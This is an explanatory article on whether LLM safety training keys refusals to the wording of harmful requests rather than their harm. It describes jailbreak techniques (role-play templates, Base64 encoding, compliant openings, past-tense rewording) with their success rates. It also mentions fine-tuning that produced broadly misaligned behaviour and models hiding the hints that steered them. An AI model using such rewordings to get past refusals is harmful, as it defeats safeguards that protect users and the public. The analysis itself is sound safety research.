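# Whether safety training learns the wording of jailbreaks or the harmfulness of requests

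## Refusal training, jailbreaks and misleading cues

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Some of that writing contains material developers don't want a public chatbot to provide, so they then train the model to refuse harmful requests. This training works well on requests that resemble the training examples but less well when someone asks for the same thing in unfamiliar words. People have shared such rewordings on social media since ChatGPT came out. One explanation is that the training ties refusal to surface features of harmful requests rather than to the harm itself. Image classifiers can make a similar error, and research on them provides the terms and the basic test for this idea.

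### How a model learns to refuse

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to refuse to help people steal garden gnomes. A training example might pair the request "How do I take my neighbour's gnome without being seen?" with the reply "I can't help with taking something that belongs to someone else." Refusal training relies on many such examples, which developers use in two main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a written refusal. Given the request, the model assigns a probability to each word of the refusal in turn, first to "I", then to "can't" given "I", and so on. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower it.

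Preference training starts from pairs of answers. One answer to the gnome question declines, another gives practical advice, and a person (or a second model following written rules) marks the refusal as better. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that the chance of answer A being preferred to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the refusal scores 2 and the other answer scores 0, that chance is about 88%. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

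Neither procedure depends on how the model arrived at its refusal. A model earns the same score on the gnome example whether it declines because theft harms the neighbour or because the request began with "How do I". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, argues more generally that fine-tuning rewards text without requiring a coherent decision procedure behind it.

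### Jailbreaks and templates

A jailbreak is a prompt worded or framed so that a safety-trained model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who wants an answer to a prompt P, which the model would refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack works if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) defines the task more broadly, as finding any input for which a judge rules that the output meets a given harmful goal, so a plain request counts as a jailbreak if the model answers it. The narrower definition is more useful for studying wording because it holds the request fixed while the phrasing changes.

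Many jailbreaks use a jailbreak template, a reusable framing that can hold any request. The standard example is a role-play in which the model speaks as a fictional character. The gnome question can be asked within that role-play.

Some attacks are also out-of-distribution, meaning that the safety training data contained nothing of their kind. Wei and colleagues called the resulting failure "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model can have a skill that its refusals do not extend to. Their leading example was Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests encoded this way and often followed them instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues thought the safety data probably contained no such strings, but they could not check. Most outside researchers studying commercial models cannot check either,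 so they usually have to infer that an attack is out-of-distribution.

Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks can succeed not only because of gaps in the safety data but also because of "competing objectives", in which the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. One of their attacks asked the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, which made a refusal unlikely to follow. Replacing the phrase with a neutral greeting removed the effect. An attack like this could work even against a model whose refusals matched the harmfulness of requests fairly well. A successful jailbreak alone therefore does not show that refusal depends on a cue, meaning a surface feature (a word, a tense, a format, a framing) that does not itself make a request harmful.

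Models can also make the opposite mistake of refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal. A model that declines everything would pass any test made only of harmful prompts. Chao and colleagues therefore matched each of the 100 harmful requests in their benchmark with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models or defences that merely detect keywords. For example, they paired a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that misused charitable donations. They concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about them.

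### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the correct answer that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example, in which a network recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" well in its training photographs.

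Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy example, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures drawn the same way, so testing on those cannot reveal which rule the network learned. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, the network fell to random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

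The toy case applies almost directly to refusal. If new harmful requests are written by the same people in the same style as the training set, a model could refuse most of them by detecting either the harm or the style. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test set in which style no longer predicts harm.

Language models showed the same weakness before anyone trained them to refuse requests. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another relied on crude cues such as shared words. They wrote a test set in which those cues mislead, and BERT, then among the best language models, did very poorly on it.

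### The two-by-two test

In a hypothetical data set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, 950 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones begin with "How do I". One possible rule, which makes no reference to harm, is to refuse every request that begins with "How do I" and answer the rest.

| Requests | Number | What the rule does | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 950 | Refuses | 100% |
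| Harmful, without the cue | 50 | Answers | 0% |
| Harmless, with the cue | 50 | Refuses | 0% |
| Harmless, without the cue | 950 | Answers | 100% |

The rule is right on 1,900 of 2,000 requests, or 95%, but a model that follows it answers every harmful request that lacks the cue and refuses harmless questions such as "How do I repot a fern?"

The 95% is the average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups, here 0%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made this contrast central to their work on spurious correlations in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and their Waterbirds data set has the same proportions as the invented one. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A standard network trained on these pictures reached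 97.3% average accuracy on new images and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what a rule that used only the background would give.

The fully trained network had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the exceptions without generalising from them. Adding a handful of counterexamples may likewise fail to remove a shortcut in refusal. Training aimed at the worst group helps. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists that approach at 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 93.5% on average. But someone must first identify the cue and label the examples by it, and even then the groups may be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally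 Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a competing method's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

For refusal, the two-by-two test compares refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the cue. If refusal depends only on whether a request is harmful, the cue won't change either rate. If refusal depends on the cue, the cue will raise the refusal rate for both kinds of request, and in the extreme case harmfulness will make no difference. Most real models will fall between these cases, so the size of the change matters more than whether there is one.

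Jailbreak experiments typically test only harmful requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same but the surface form changes and the model no longer refuses. That description is accurate, but several different faults would produce the same failure. For example, the framing may have confused the model or made it more compliant in general. If the model has learned a shortcut, it should also wrongly refuse harmless requests that contain the cue, which a study cannot observe unless it tests harmless requests too.

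The test needs roughly equal numbers of requests from the four groups, because a random sample of 200 from the invented data would contain about five from each of the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test images across backgrounds for this reason. Changing the cue must also not change how harmful the request is. This is easy with a background of trees but harder with language. A change of tense can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer, but it may also turn a request for instructions into a question about history.

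### Two forms of the worry

The claim that models learn wording instead of harm covers two separate possibilities, and they call for different evidence.

One possibility is that models learn to refuse the plain wording of harmful requests, because safety data contain many blunt questions. Such models would then answer harmful requests that are worded differently, and refuse innocent questions that happen to sound blunt or dangerous. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) reports that safety-trained models are vulnerable to natural prompts that are related in meaning to harmful ones but were produced without adversarial intent.

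The other possibility is that refusal attaches to known jailbreak templates. Developers collect successful attacks, pair them with refusals and train on the result. *Foundational Challenges* calls this the standard way of patching flaws but questions how far it generalizes. The examples are few because people often find the attacks by hand. The model may learn what the developer intended, but the survey considers it more likely to learn spurious features of the examples, since the spurious rule is often simpler. It calls this outcome "superficial alignment". Such a model refuses a harmful request in a role-play it was trained on but answers the same request in a new one. It may also refuse a harmless request, such as one for a bedtime story, if the user presents it in the old role-play.

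The obvious remedy for the plain-wording problem is to train on disguised requests, but using only a few disguises could cause the template problem. A falling success rate for old attacks therefore does not show whether the model has learned to look past the framing or to refuse the framing itself. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the model on harmful requests in new templates or harmless requests in old ones.

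*Safety Mirage* (2025) examined safety fine-tuned models that take both images and text. Changing the first word of a question could make the models answer an unsafe request, and a different first word could make them refuse a harmless one.

### How attack success is measured

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Papers differ in how many tries each request gets and who decides whether an answer is harmful, and these differences change the rate a great deal.

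If an attacker may try each request K times and one success is enough, the success rate measures how many requests succeeded at least once. If each try has a fixed and independent chance p of success, a request succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, although the attack is no better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison. One method scored 89% using the best of 392 answers per request, while the other scored 31% using a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2 that an earlier comparison had ranked among the safest models. With 50 tries per request and a high setting for randomness,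 83% succeeded. The best jailbreak in that earlier comparison had reached 88%, under a somewhat different judge.

The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest judge is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching. The success rate was only 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness, which moved the attack from first of the eight to last. Nguyen and colleagues also read the selected answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Keyword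 matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no help with the request.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each received and how those attempts were arranged. An attack that rewrites the request scored 64% under the original settings and 16% under the new ones, while a nested science-fiction story rose from 32% to 66%. The study is small, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment, validate their model judge against independent labels or claim statistical significance. Still, the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too wide to attribute to noise, and the translated-back answers explain a good part of it.

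Chao and colleagues compared automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. Keyword matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and a large Llama 3 model with a suitable prompt agreed 90.7% of the time. Keyword matching also flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases as successful attacks. If that error rate carried over to another experiment, an attack that never worked would still appear to succeed about 64% of the time.

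Decent overall accuracy does not remove the problem. If a judge catches a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, it will on average report a true success rate of a as ta + f(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge overestimates one rate and underestimates the other, reporting 60% and 46%. The same can happen in a two-by-two test that compares prompts with and without the cue. If the cue makes answers longer, stranger or less fluent, and the judge makes more errors on such answers, the result will look like an effect of the cue on refusal.

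Jailbreak tests can also include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that only one clearly violated the policy it was meant to violate. Answering such prompts raises the attack success rate even though the answers are acceptable.

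For these reasons, it is risky to compare rates from different papers. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable if they use the same requests, number of attempts and judge with and without the cue, and if someone has checked that the judge errs equally often in both conditions.

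## Why training data could teach the wording instead of the harm

A careful measurement can show that rewording a request gets past a model's refusals without showing why. The shortcut explanation is that the model learned from its training data to recognize the wording of harmful requests instead of the harm.

1. Developers take harmful requests from a few sources, so the safety data contain only some of the ways people phrase such requests.
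2. In these data, certain cues accompany harm nearly every time.
3. A rule that follows the cue therefore fits the data about as well as a rule that follows the harm.
4. Training tends to settle on the simpler rule, which is often the cue.
5. An attacker keeps the harm and drops the cue, and the model answers.

The evidence that training tends to produce simple rules comes mostly from image classifiers and artificial data. It makes it plausible that models learn a shortcut for deciding what to refuse, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

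### How cues come to accompany harm

The person who decides what a training request asks for usually also decides how to word it. Suppose a developer pays a contractor to write 500 requests about stealing garden gnomes and takes the harmless requests from ordinary conversations. The contractor writes short, blunt questions, while ordinary users say hello, explain their situation and make typos. Bluntness then predicts harm in this data. Another 5,000 requests from the same contractor would not weaken the link, because they would be blunt too.

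*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes such a link to a common cause. In its causal graph, the curator's intent determines both the task the examples teach and some incidental property they all share, and the model cannot determine from the data which of the two to learn. The paper illustrates this with an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on computer code with hidden security flaws. Another model had written the code under instructions that suggested a malicious programmer. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice. This did not happen when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, so the framing must have made the difference.

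The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a property from fine-tuning that nobody meant to teach. It is less direct evidence about refusal, because a malicious persona changes how a model answers everything, while a cue for refusal changes which requests it declines.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also argue that developers should remove the correlation but leave the incidental property alone, since the model may need it for other purposes. Their method fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest shared direction in the weight changes, then fine-tunes again from the start while blocking changes along that direction. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. They did not try it on refusal, where it might work less well because the method assumes a varied task and a uniform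 incidental property. Refusals are themselves very uniform, so the strongest shared direction could be refusal itself.

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) warn that unplanned properties of a data set, which they call "implicit variables", can introduce biases. But they classify jailbreaks on the assumption that whoever built the data has dealt with these properties, so their classification sets aside the problem that the shortcut argument is about.

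### Two rules that fit the same data

More data of the same kind won't show which rule a model has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out examples from the same source. They studied systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Versions with the same score on ordinary tests behaved differently on tests designed to expose shortcuts. Changing the seed alone could produce models with different shortcuts.

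D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use the cue. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture did not show, so the ink carried real information. Refusal is usually different, because anyone can tell from the gnome question that it concerns theft, and a model that can detect the theft would not become more accurate by also using the question's bluntness. A structural conflict could still arise if annotators label harm inconsistently and the cue matches their labels better than the harm does.

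A developer could test whether the data determine what a model learns by repeating refusal training with several random seeds and testing each copy on matched requests with and without the wording cue. If the copies differ in how much they depend on the cue, the data didn't determine whether a model would rely on it. If they all depend on it, either relying on the cue improves performance on the training data or the training procedure is consistently biased toward it.

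The reasons a model gives for refusing don't show whether it responded to the harm or the wording. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes experiments in which a hint in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion that one option was correct, steered models towards wrong answers. The models gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the hint. Likewise, a model could cite the neighbour's property rights in a refusal that depended on the words "How do I".

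### Why training might prefer the cue

Underspecification alone could just as well lead training to a model that goes by harm, so the argument also needs a reason why training would tend to favour the wording. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with swans and bears. A classifier that looks only at colour gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while one that looks at shape could get almost everything right but needs a more complicated boundary.

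Shah and colleagues tested whether networks tend to rely on simple or complex features, using data sets in which they could measure simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes. In one data set, a single cut-off on the simple feature separated the two classes, while each complex feature arranged them in five alternating bands. Every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own.

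The researchers then shuffled features among the test examples to break their link to the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature, so they could learn the complex ones.

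The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Applying these results to refusal requires two assumptions. The first is that spurious features in real data are simple, which Shah and colleagues only hypothesise. The second is that the bias towards simple features extends to language models. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and prove the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models.

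Refusal training begins with a model already trained on a great deal of text about theft, fraud and poisoning, so the other assumption, that the model starts from nothing, does not hold. Detecting "How do I" would be simpler than detecting theft for a model that starts from nothing, but a pretrained model may already have an internal feature for theft that is just as easy to use. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on what the model learned before refusal training.

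### How an easy cue uses up the training signal

Gradient starvation is one possible mechanism for this preference. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for cross-entropy loss, which supervised fine-tuning also uses.

Logistic regression is enough to show how it works. Give each request two numbers: c is +1 if the cue is present and −1 if it is absent, and h is +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The model computes a score f = ac + bh and refuses if f is positive. The margin m of a training example is f if the model should refuse and −f if it should answer, so a large positive margin means that the model is right and confident. The loss is log(1 + e^−m). Each training step raises b, the weight on harm, in proportion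 to the average over all examples of

g = 1/(1 + e^m).

At the start, a and b are zero, so every example has a margin of 0 and g = 0.5. Suppose the model learns the cue first, until the cue alone gives a margin of 4. An ordinary example, in which cue and harm agree, now has g = 1/(1 + e^4), or about 0.018. If all the examples are ordinary, b grows at less than 4% of its original speed, although the model has learned nothing about harm. The same thing can happen in reward models, which use the same loss with the difference between two answers' scores as the margin.

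A counterexample is a harmless request with the cue or a harmful one without it. Its margin is −4 and its g is about 0.98. If 5% of the data are counterexamples, they contribute 0.05 × 0.98 ≈ 0.049 to the average and the ordinary examples contribute 0.95 × 0.018 ≈ 0.017, so the counterexamples supply about three quarters of the remaining signal.

| Counterexamples in the data | Average g at a cue margin of 4 | Share from counterexamples |
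|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.019 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.028 | 36% |
| 5% | 0.066 | 74% |

With 5% counterexamples, the cue alone would not reach a margin of 4. Ordinary examples push its weight up and counterexamples push it down, and these effects balance at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. With enough training, this model would come to rely almost entirely on h, because only h is correct on every example.

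By this calculation, the starvation argument holds only if counterexamples make up well under 2% of the data. Anyone with access to the data can check this by counting the harmless requests that contain the cue and the harmful requests that lack it.

Counterexamples are less likely to teach a real network to use harm than this calculation suggests. Logistic regression is given h as a number, but a network has to infer harm from the words. A large network can also memorise each counterexample separately, as the Waterbirds network seems to have done, without learning anything general.

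Shah and colleagues weakened their simple feature until it was right only 95% of the time, while the complex features were still right every time. Their networks were 98% to 99.9% accurate on the training data but only about 95% accurate on new data, where they still relied on the simple feature alone.

*Gradient Starvation* reports similar failures on images. Blond men made up 0.85% of a collection of 162,000 celebrity portraits. A standard network classified hair colour with 94.6% accuracy on average, but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group.

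In another experiment, the researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures. On a test set where colour usually matched the wrong label, a standard network scored 23.7%, while a network trained on grey pictures scored 73.0%. Counterexamples were common in the training data, but the researchers had also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. This is a structural conflict in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. A network can therefore learn a shortcut even when counterexamples are common, especially where labels are unreliable.

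*Gradient Starvation* proves that when a very wide network learns two classes from two features whose learning is linked, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The paper proposes penalizing large outputs to keep the network from becoming too confident in an easy feature. The penalty raised accuracy to 83.2% on the group of portraits where accuracy was lowest, while average accuracy fell to 91.6%.

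On the coloured digits, the penalised network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. The paper compares this to a chess book with red arrows marking the best moves. Learning the arrows does no harm if the student also learns chess. Similarly, a model that refuses both blunt requests and harmful ones would annoy people who ask blunt but harmless questions, but an attacker could not get past it by making a harmful request less blunt.

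### Whether the training method matters

Refusal training can use imitation or preferences, and models might pick up shortcuts more easily from one than the other. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods were supervised fine-tuning; direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model; and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The researchers put a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested the models on a wider range of examples.

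The table gives the average accuracy of the three models for five of the nine patterns, with the 10% condition first.

| Task and pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage; the right reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions about a passage; the answer is in its last 70% | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
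| Questions about a passage; right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Arithmetic; right solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic; right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

Adding a date or a few words to the right answers made little difference. The largest drop came when the training data almost always rewarded the reply "no answer", the condition in the study that most resembles over-refusal. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can be vulnerable to superficial patterns in arithmetic, but its accuracy in both arithmetic tests started low and rose as the pattern became more common.

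The comparison between methods is also uneven. Supervised fine-tuning used three passes through the data and a learning rate four to seven times that of the preference methods, which used one pass, so its larger drops may only mean that it changed the models more. None of the tasks involved refusing harmful requests, and most of the patterns were in the answers, whereas a refusal cue is in the prompt. The study is a reason to doubt that every strong correlation becomes a shortcut, but it does not show which method is safer for refusal.

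### Rival explanations

The table below shows what the shortcut explanation and its rivals predict in the two-by-two test when the cue is the training data's blunt wording and the attacker replaces that wording.

| Explanation | Harmful, with cue | Harmful, without cue | Harmless, with cue | Harmless, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Competing objectives | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
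| Mismatched generalization | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Too few examples on the topic | Often answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Failure to understand | Refuses | Useless reply | Answers | Useless reply |
| Ambiguous request | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |

The best evidence for competing objectives comes from pairs of attacks that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The enthusiastic opening phrase produced harmful answers to 22% of them, compared with 6% for the neutral greeting and 3% for the plain requests. A list of rules against typical refusal phrases succeeded on 25%, compared with none when the rules were reversed. The two versions in each pair have nearly the same format, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain much of the difference. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective, which in the method behind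 GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT also penalised departures from the pretrained model. A larger model would not remove that tension.

Wei and colleagues' evidence for mismatched generalization is weaker than their Base64 example suggests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. When only the request was encoded, the rate was 9%, or three requests out of 32. Asking for an encoded reply may have made refusal harder for reasons other than mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues expect this kind of failure to grow as larger models acquire more skills.

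Peláez-González and colleagues describe a different kind of gap, where the safety data include a harmful subject but too few examples of it. A model might then handle most requests about theft well but be trained on little about gnome theft. Even a plainly worded request about gnome theft would often succeed, and rewording would matter less than the topic.

A model may also fail to refuse an encoded request because it cannot read the encoding. GPT-3.5 gave unclear replies to 91% of the Base64 requests and harmful answers to only 3%. It also failed a harmless Base64 question that GPT-4 answered correctly.

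Finally, the rewording may have made the request less harmful, as changing the tense can. A thief or a local historian could ask, "How did gnome thieves avoid being seen in the 1980s?" A developer might be content for the model to answer, in which case answering is not a mistake.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

In the table, only a shortcut makes the model refuse harmless requests that contain the cue. Wei and colleagues report a little evidence on this from Claude v1.3, a 2023 Anthropic model, with role-play templates as the cue. Under two popular templates, the model refused all 32 harmful requests and also failed the unicorn question, as a model that refuses the template itself would. Under a third, it refused all 32 but correctly answered "unicorn". Under a fourth, it answered "unicorn" but gave harmful answers to 9% of the harmful requests. This is very weak evidence,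 because each template was tested with only one harmless question.

Even if the model shows no extra refusals among harmless requests, it may have learned to refuse only requests that are both harmful and blunt. That rule gives the same four results as mismatched generalization, and training will not correct it unless the data include harmful requests in other wordings.

To test for competing objectives, researchers can replace the attacker's instruction with a neutral one of the same length and format and see whether the model refuses again. They can ask harmless questions in the same code or style to check whether the model understands it. To detect ambiguity, they can have people who have not seen the original request rate how harmful the new version is, and have experts judge whether the model's answer would help someone carry out the original aim.

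The explanations also differ on whether robustness to one kind of attack should carry over to another. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same harmful requests. One copy sees them in uniform wording and the other in varied wording. If the uniform copy has learned a shortcut, the varied copy should refuse more often, even when the requests use wordings that neither copy has seen. If the problem is missing coverage, the varied copy should do better only on wordings similar to those in its training data. If the attack exploits competing objectives, varied wording alone should help very little.

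## Harmful requests put in the past tense or in ordinary paraphrase

A change of tense leaves most of a request's words in place, so it is a simple test of how much refusal depends on wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned harmful requests into questions about the past, and several leading models of that year answered most of them. Ordinary paraphrase had a much weaker effect, although its headline figures look similar. Companies have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones differ widely in how they respond to rewording.

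### The past-tense experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten kinds of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question in the past tense. "Explain how to steal a garden gnome" would become "How did people steal garden gnomes?" They added no role-play, no code and no instruction to comply. They tried each request up to 20 times, with a new rewrite each time, and counted it as a success if any answer was harmful. GPT-4 judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the answer fully carried out the original request.

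GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, gave harmful answers to 1% of the plain requests. When the requests were put in the past tense, it did so for 57% on a single attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. The table gives rates for up to 20 attempts because the paper reports a single-attempt rate only for GPT-4o. The last column comes from a second judge, Llama 3 70B, which had to find specific details in an answer before calling it unsafe.

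| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

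R2D2 had the highest rate even though its developers had trained it against adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that a program optimises to defeat refusal. According to the second judge, this older attack, with suffixes optimised on another model, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. By the same judge, past-tense questions worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

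Repetition doesn't explain the jump. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues sent GPT-4o each plain JailbreakBench request 100 times, and only 3% of the requests succeeded even once. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) allowed 80 attempts and got 11%. Both studies used other judges, but 11% is far below the 57% that one past-tense attempt achieved.

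The past tense worked better on some requests than others. With GPT-4o, 12 of the 100 requests failed on all 20 attempts, whereas practically none would have if each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. For most models, the attack nearly always worked on hacking, fraud and economic harm, but it worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that requests in these last three categories keep conspicuous words after the rewrite, and that these words are enough to trigger a refusal.

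Allowing 20 attempts per request also gives the judge 20 chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable answers would report a 64% success rate for an attack that never worked. GPT-4 evidently flagged few outright refusals, because the success rate of future-tense questions against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 5% after 20 attempts. Vague answers are a bigger risk. Addepalli and colleagues tested judges on answers labelled by people, and one version of GPT-4 with the same instructions wrongly flagged 16.8% of the safe ones.

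### Whether a question about history asks for less

The experiment would provide little evidence about shortcuts if the models had only given harmless history, such as an account of gnome theft in the 1980s.

The judging guards against this to some extent, because both model judges compared the answer with the original request, so a history lesson with no usable method should have failed. Under the second judge, GPT-4o's rate dropped from 88% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 53% to 25% and Llama 3 8B's from 27% to 9%. So quite a few of the answers were probably too vague to help anyone, but most of GPT-4o's successes still counted under the stricter judge.

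The history explanation is more convincing for requests for something specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, than for requests for a method. A question about how people wrote such poems doesn't ask for a new one, but a method that worked in the 1980s often still works, so a full answer about the past can be as dangerous as one about the present. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that their attack usually succeeded when general knowledge was enough, as with a recipe, and was sometimes less effective when the request called for something specific.

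Future-tense questions provide another check because they don't involve history. They succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 59% of requests to Gemma 2, so most of the effect on those two models must have another cause. But the future tense barely worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a more lenient attitude to history could account for nearly all of the difference. The paper's appendix prints the past-tense rewriting instructions under the future-tense heading, so readers can't use it to check how the future-tense questions were produced.

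Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons why harmful requests get past refusals more often in the past tense than in the future tense. The training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or models may treat the past as more benign. OpenAI's o1 models provide some support for the second reason. Their reasoning summaries often included an acknowledgment that a request might be harmful before the model answered it as history. In those cases, the model identified the possible harm but misjudged how to respond.

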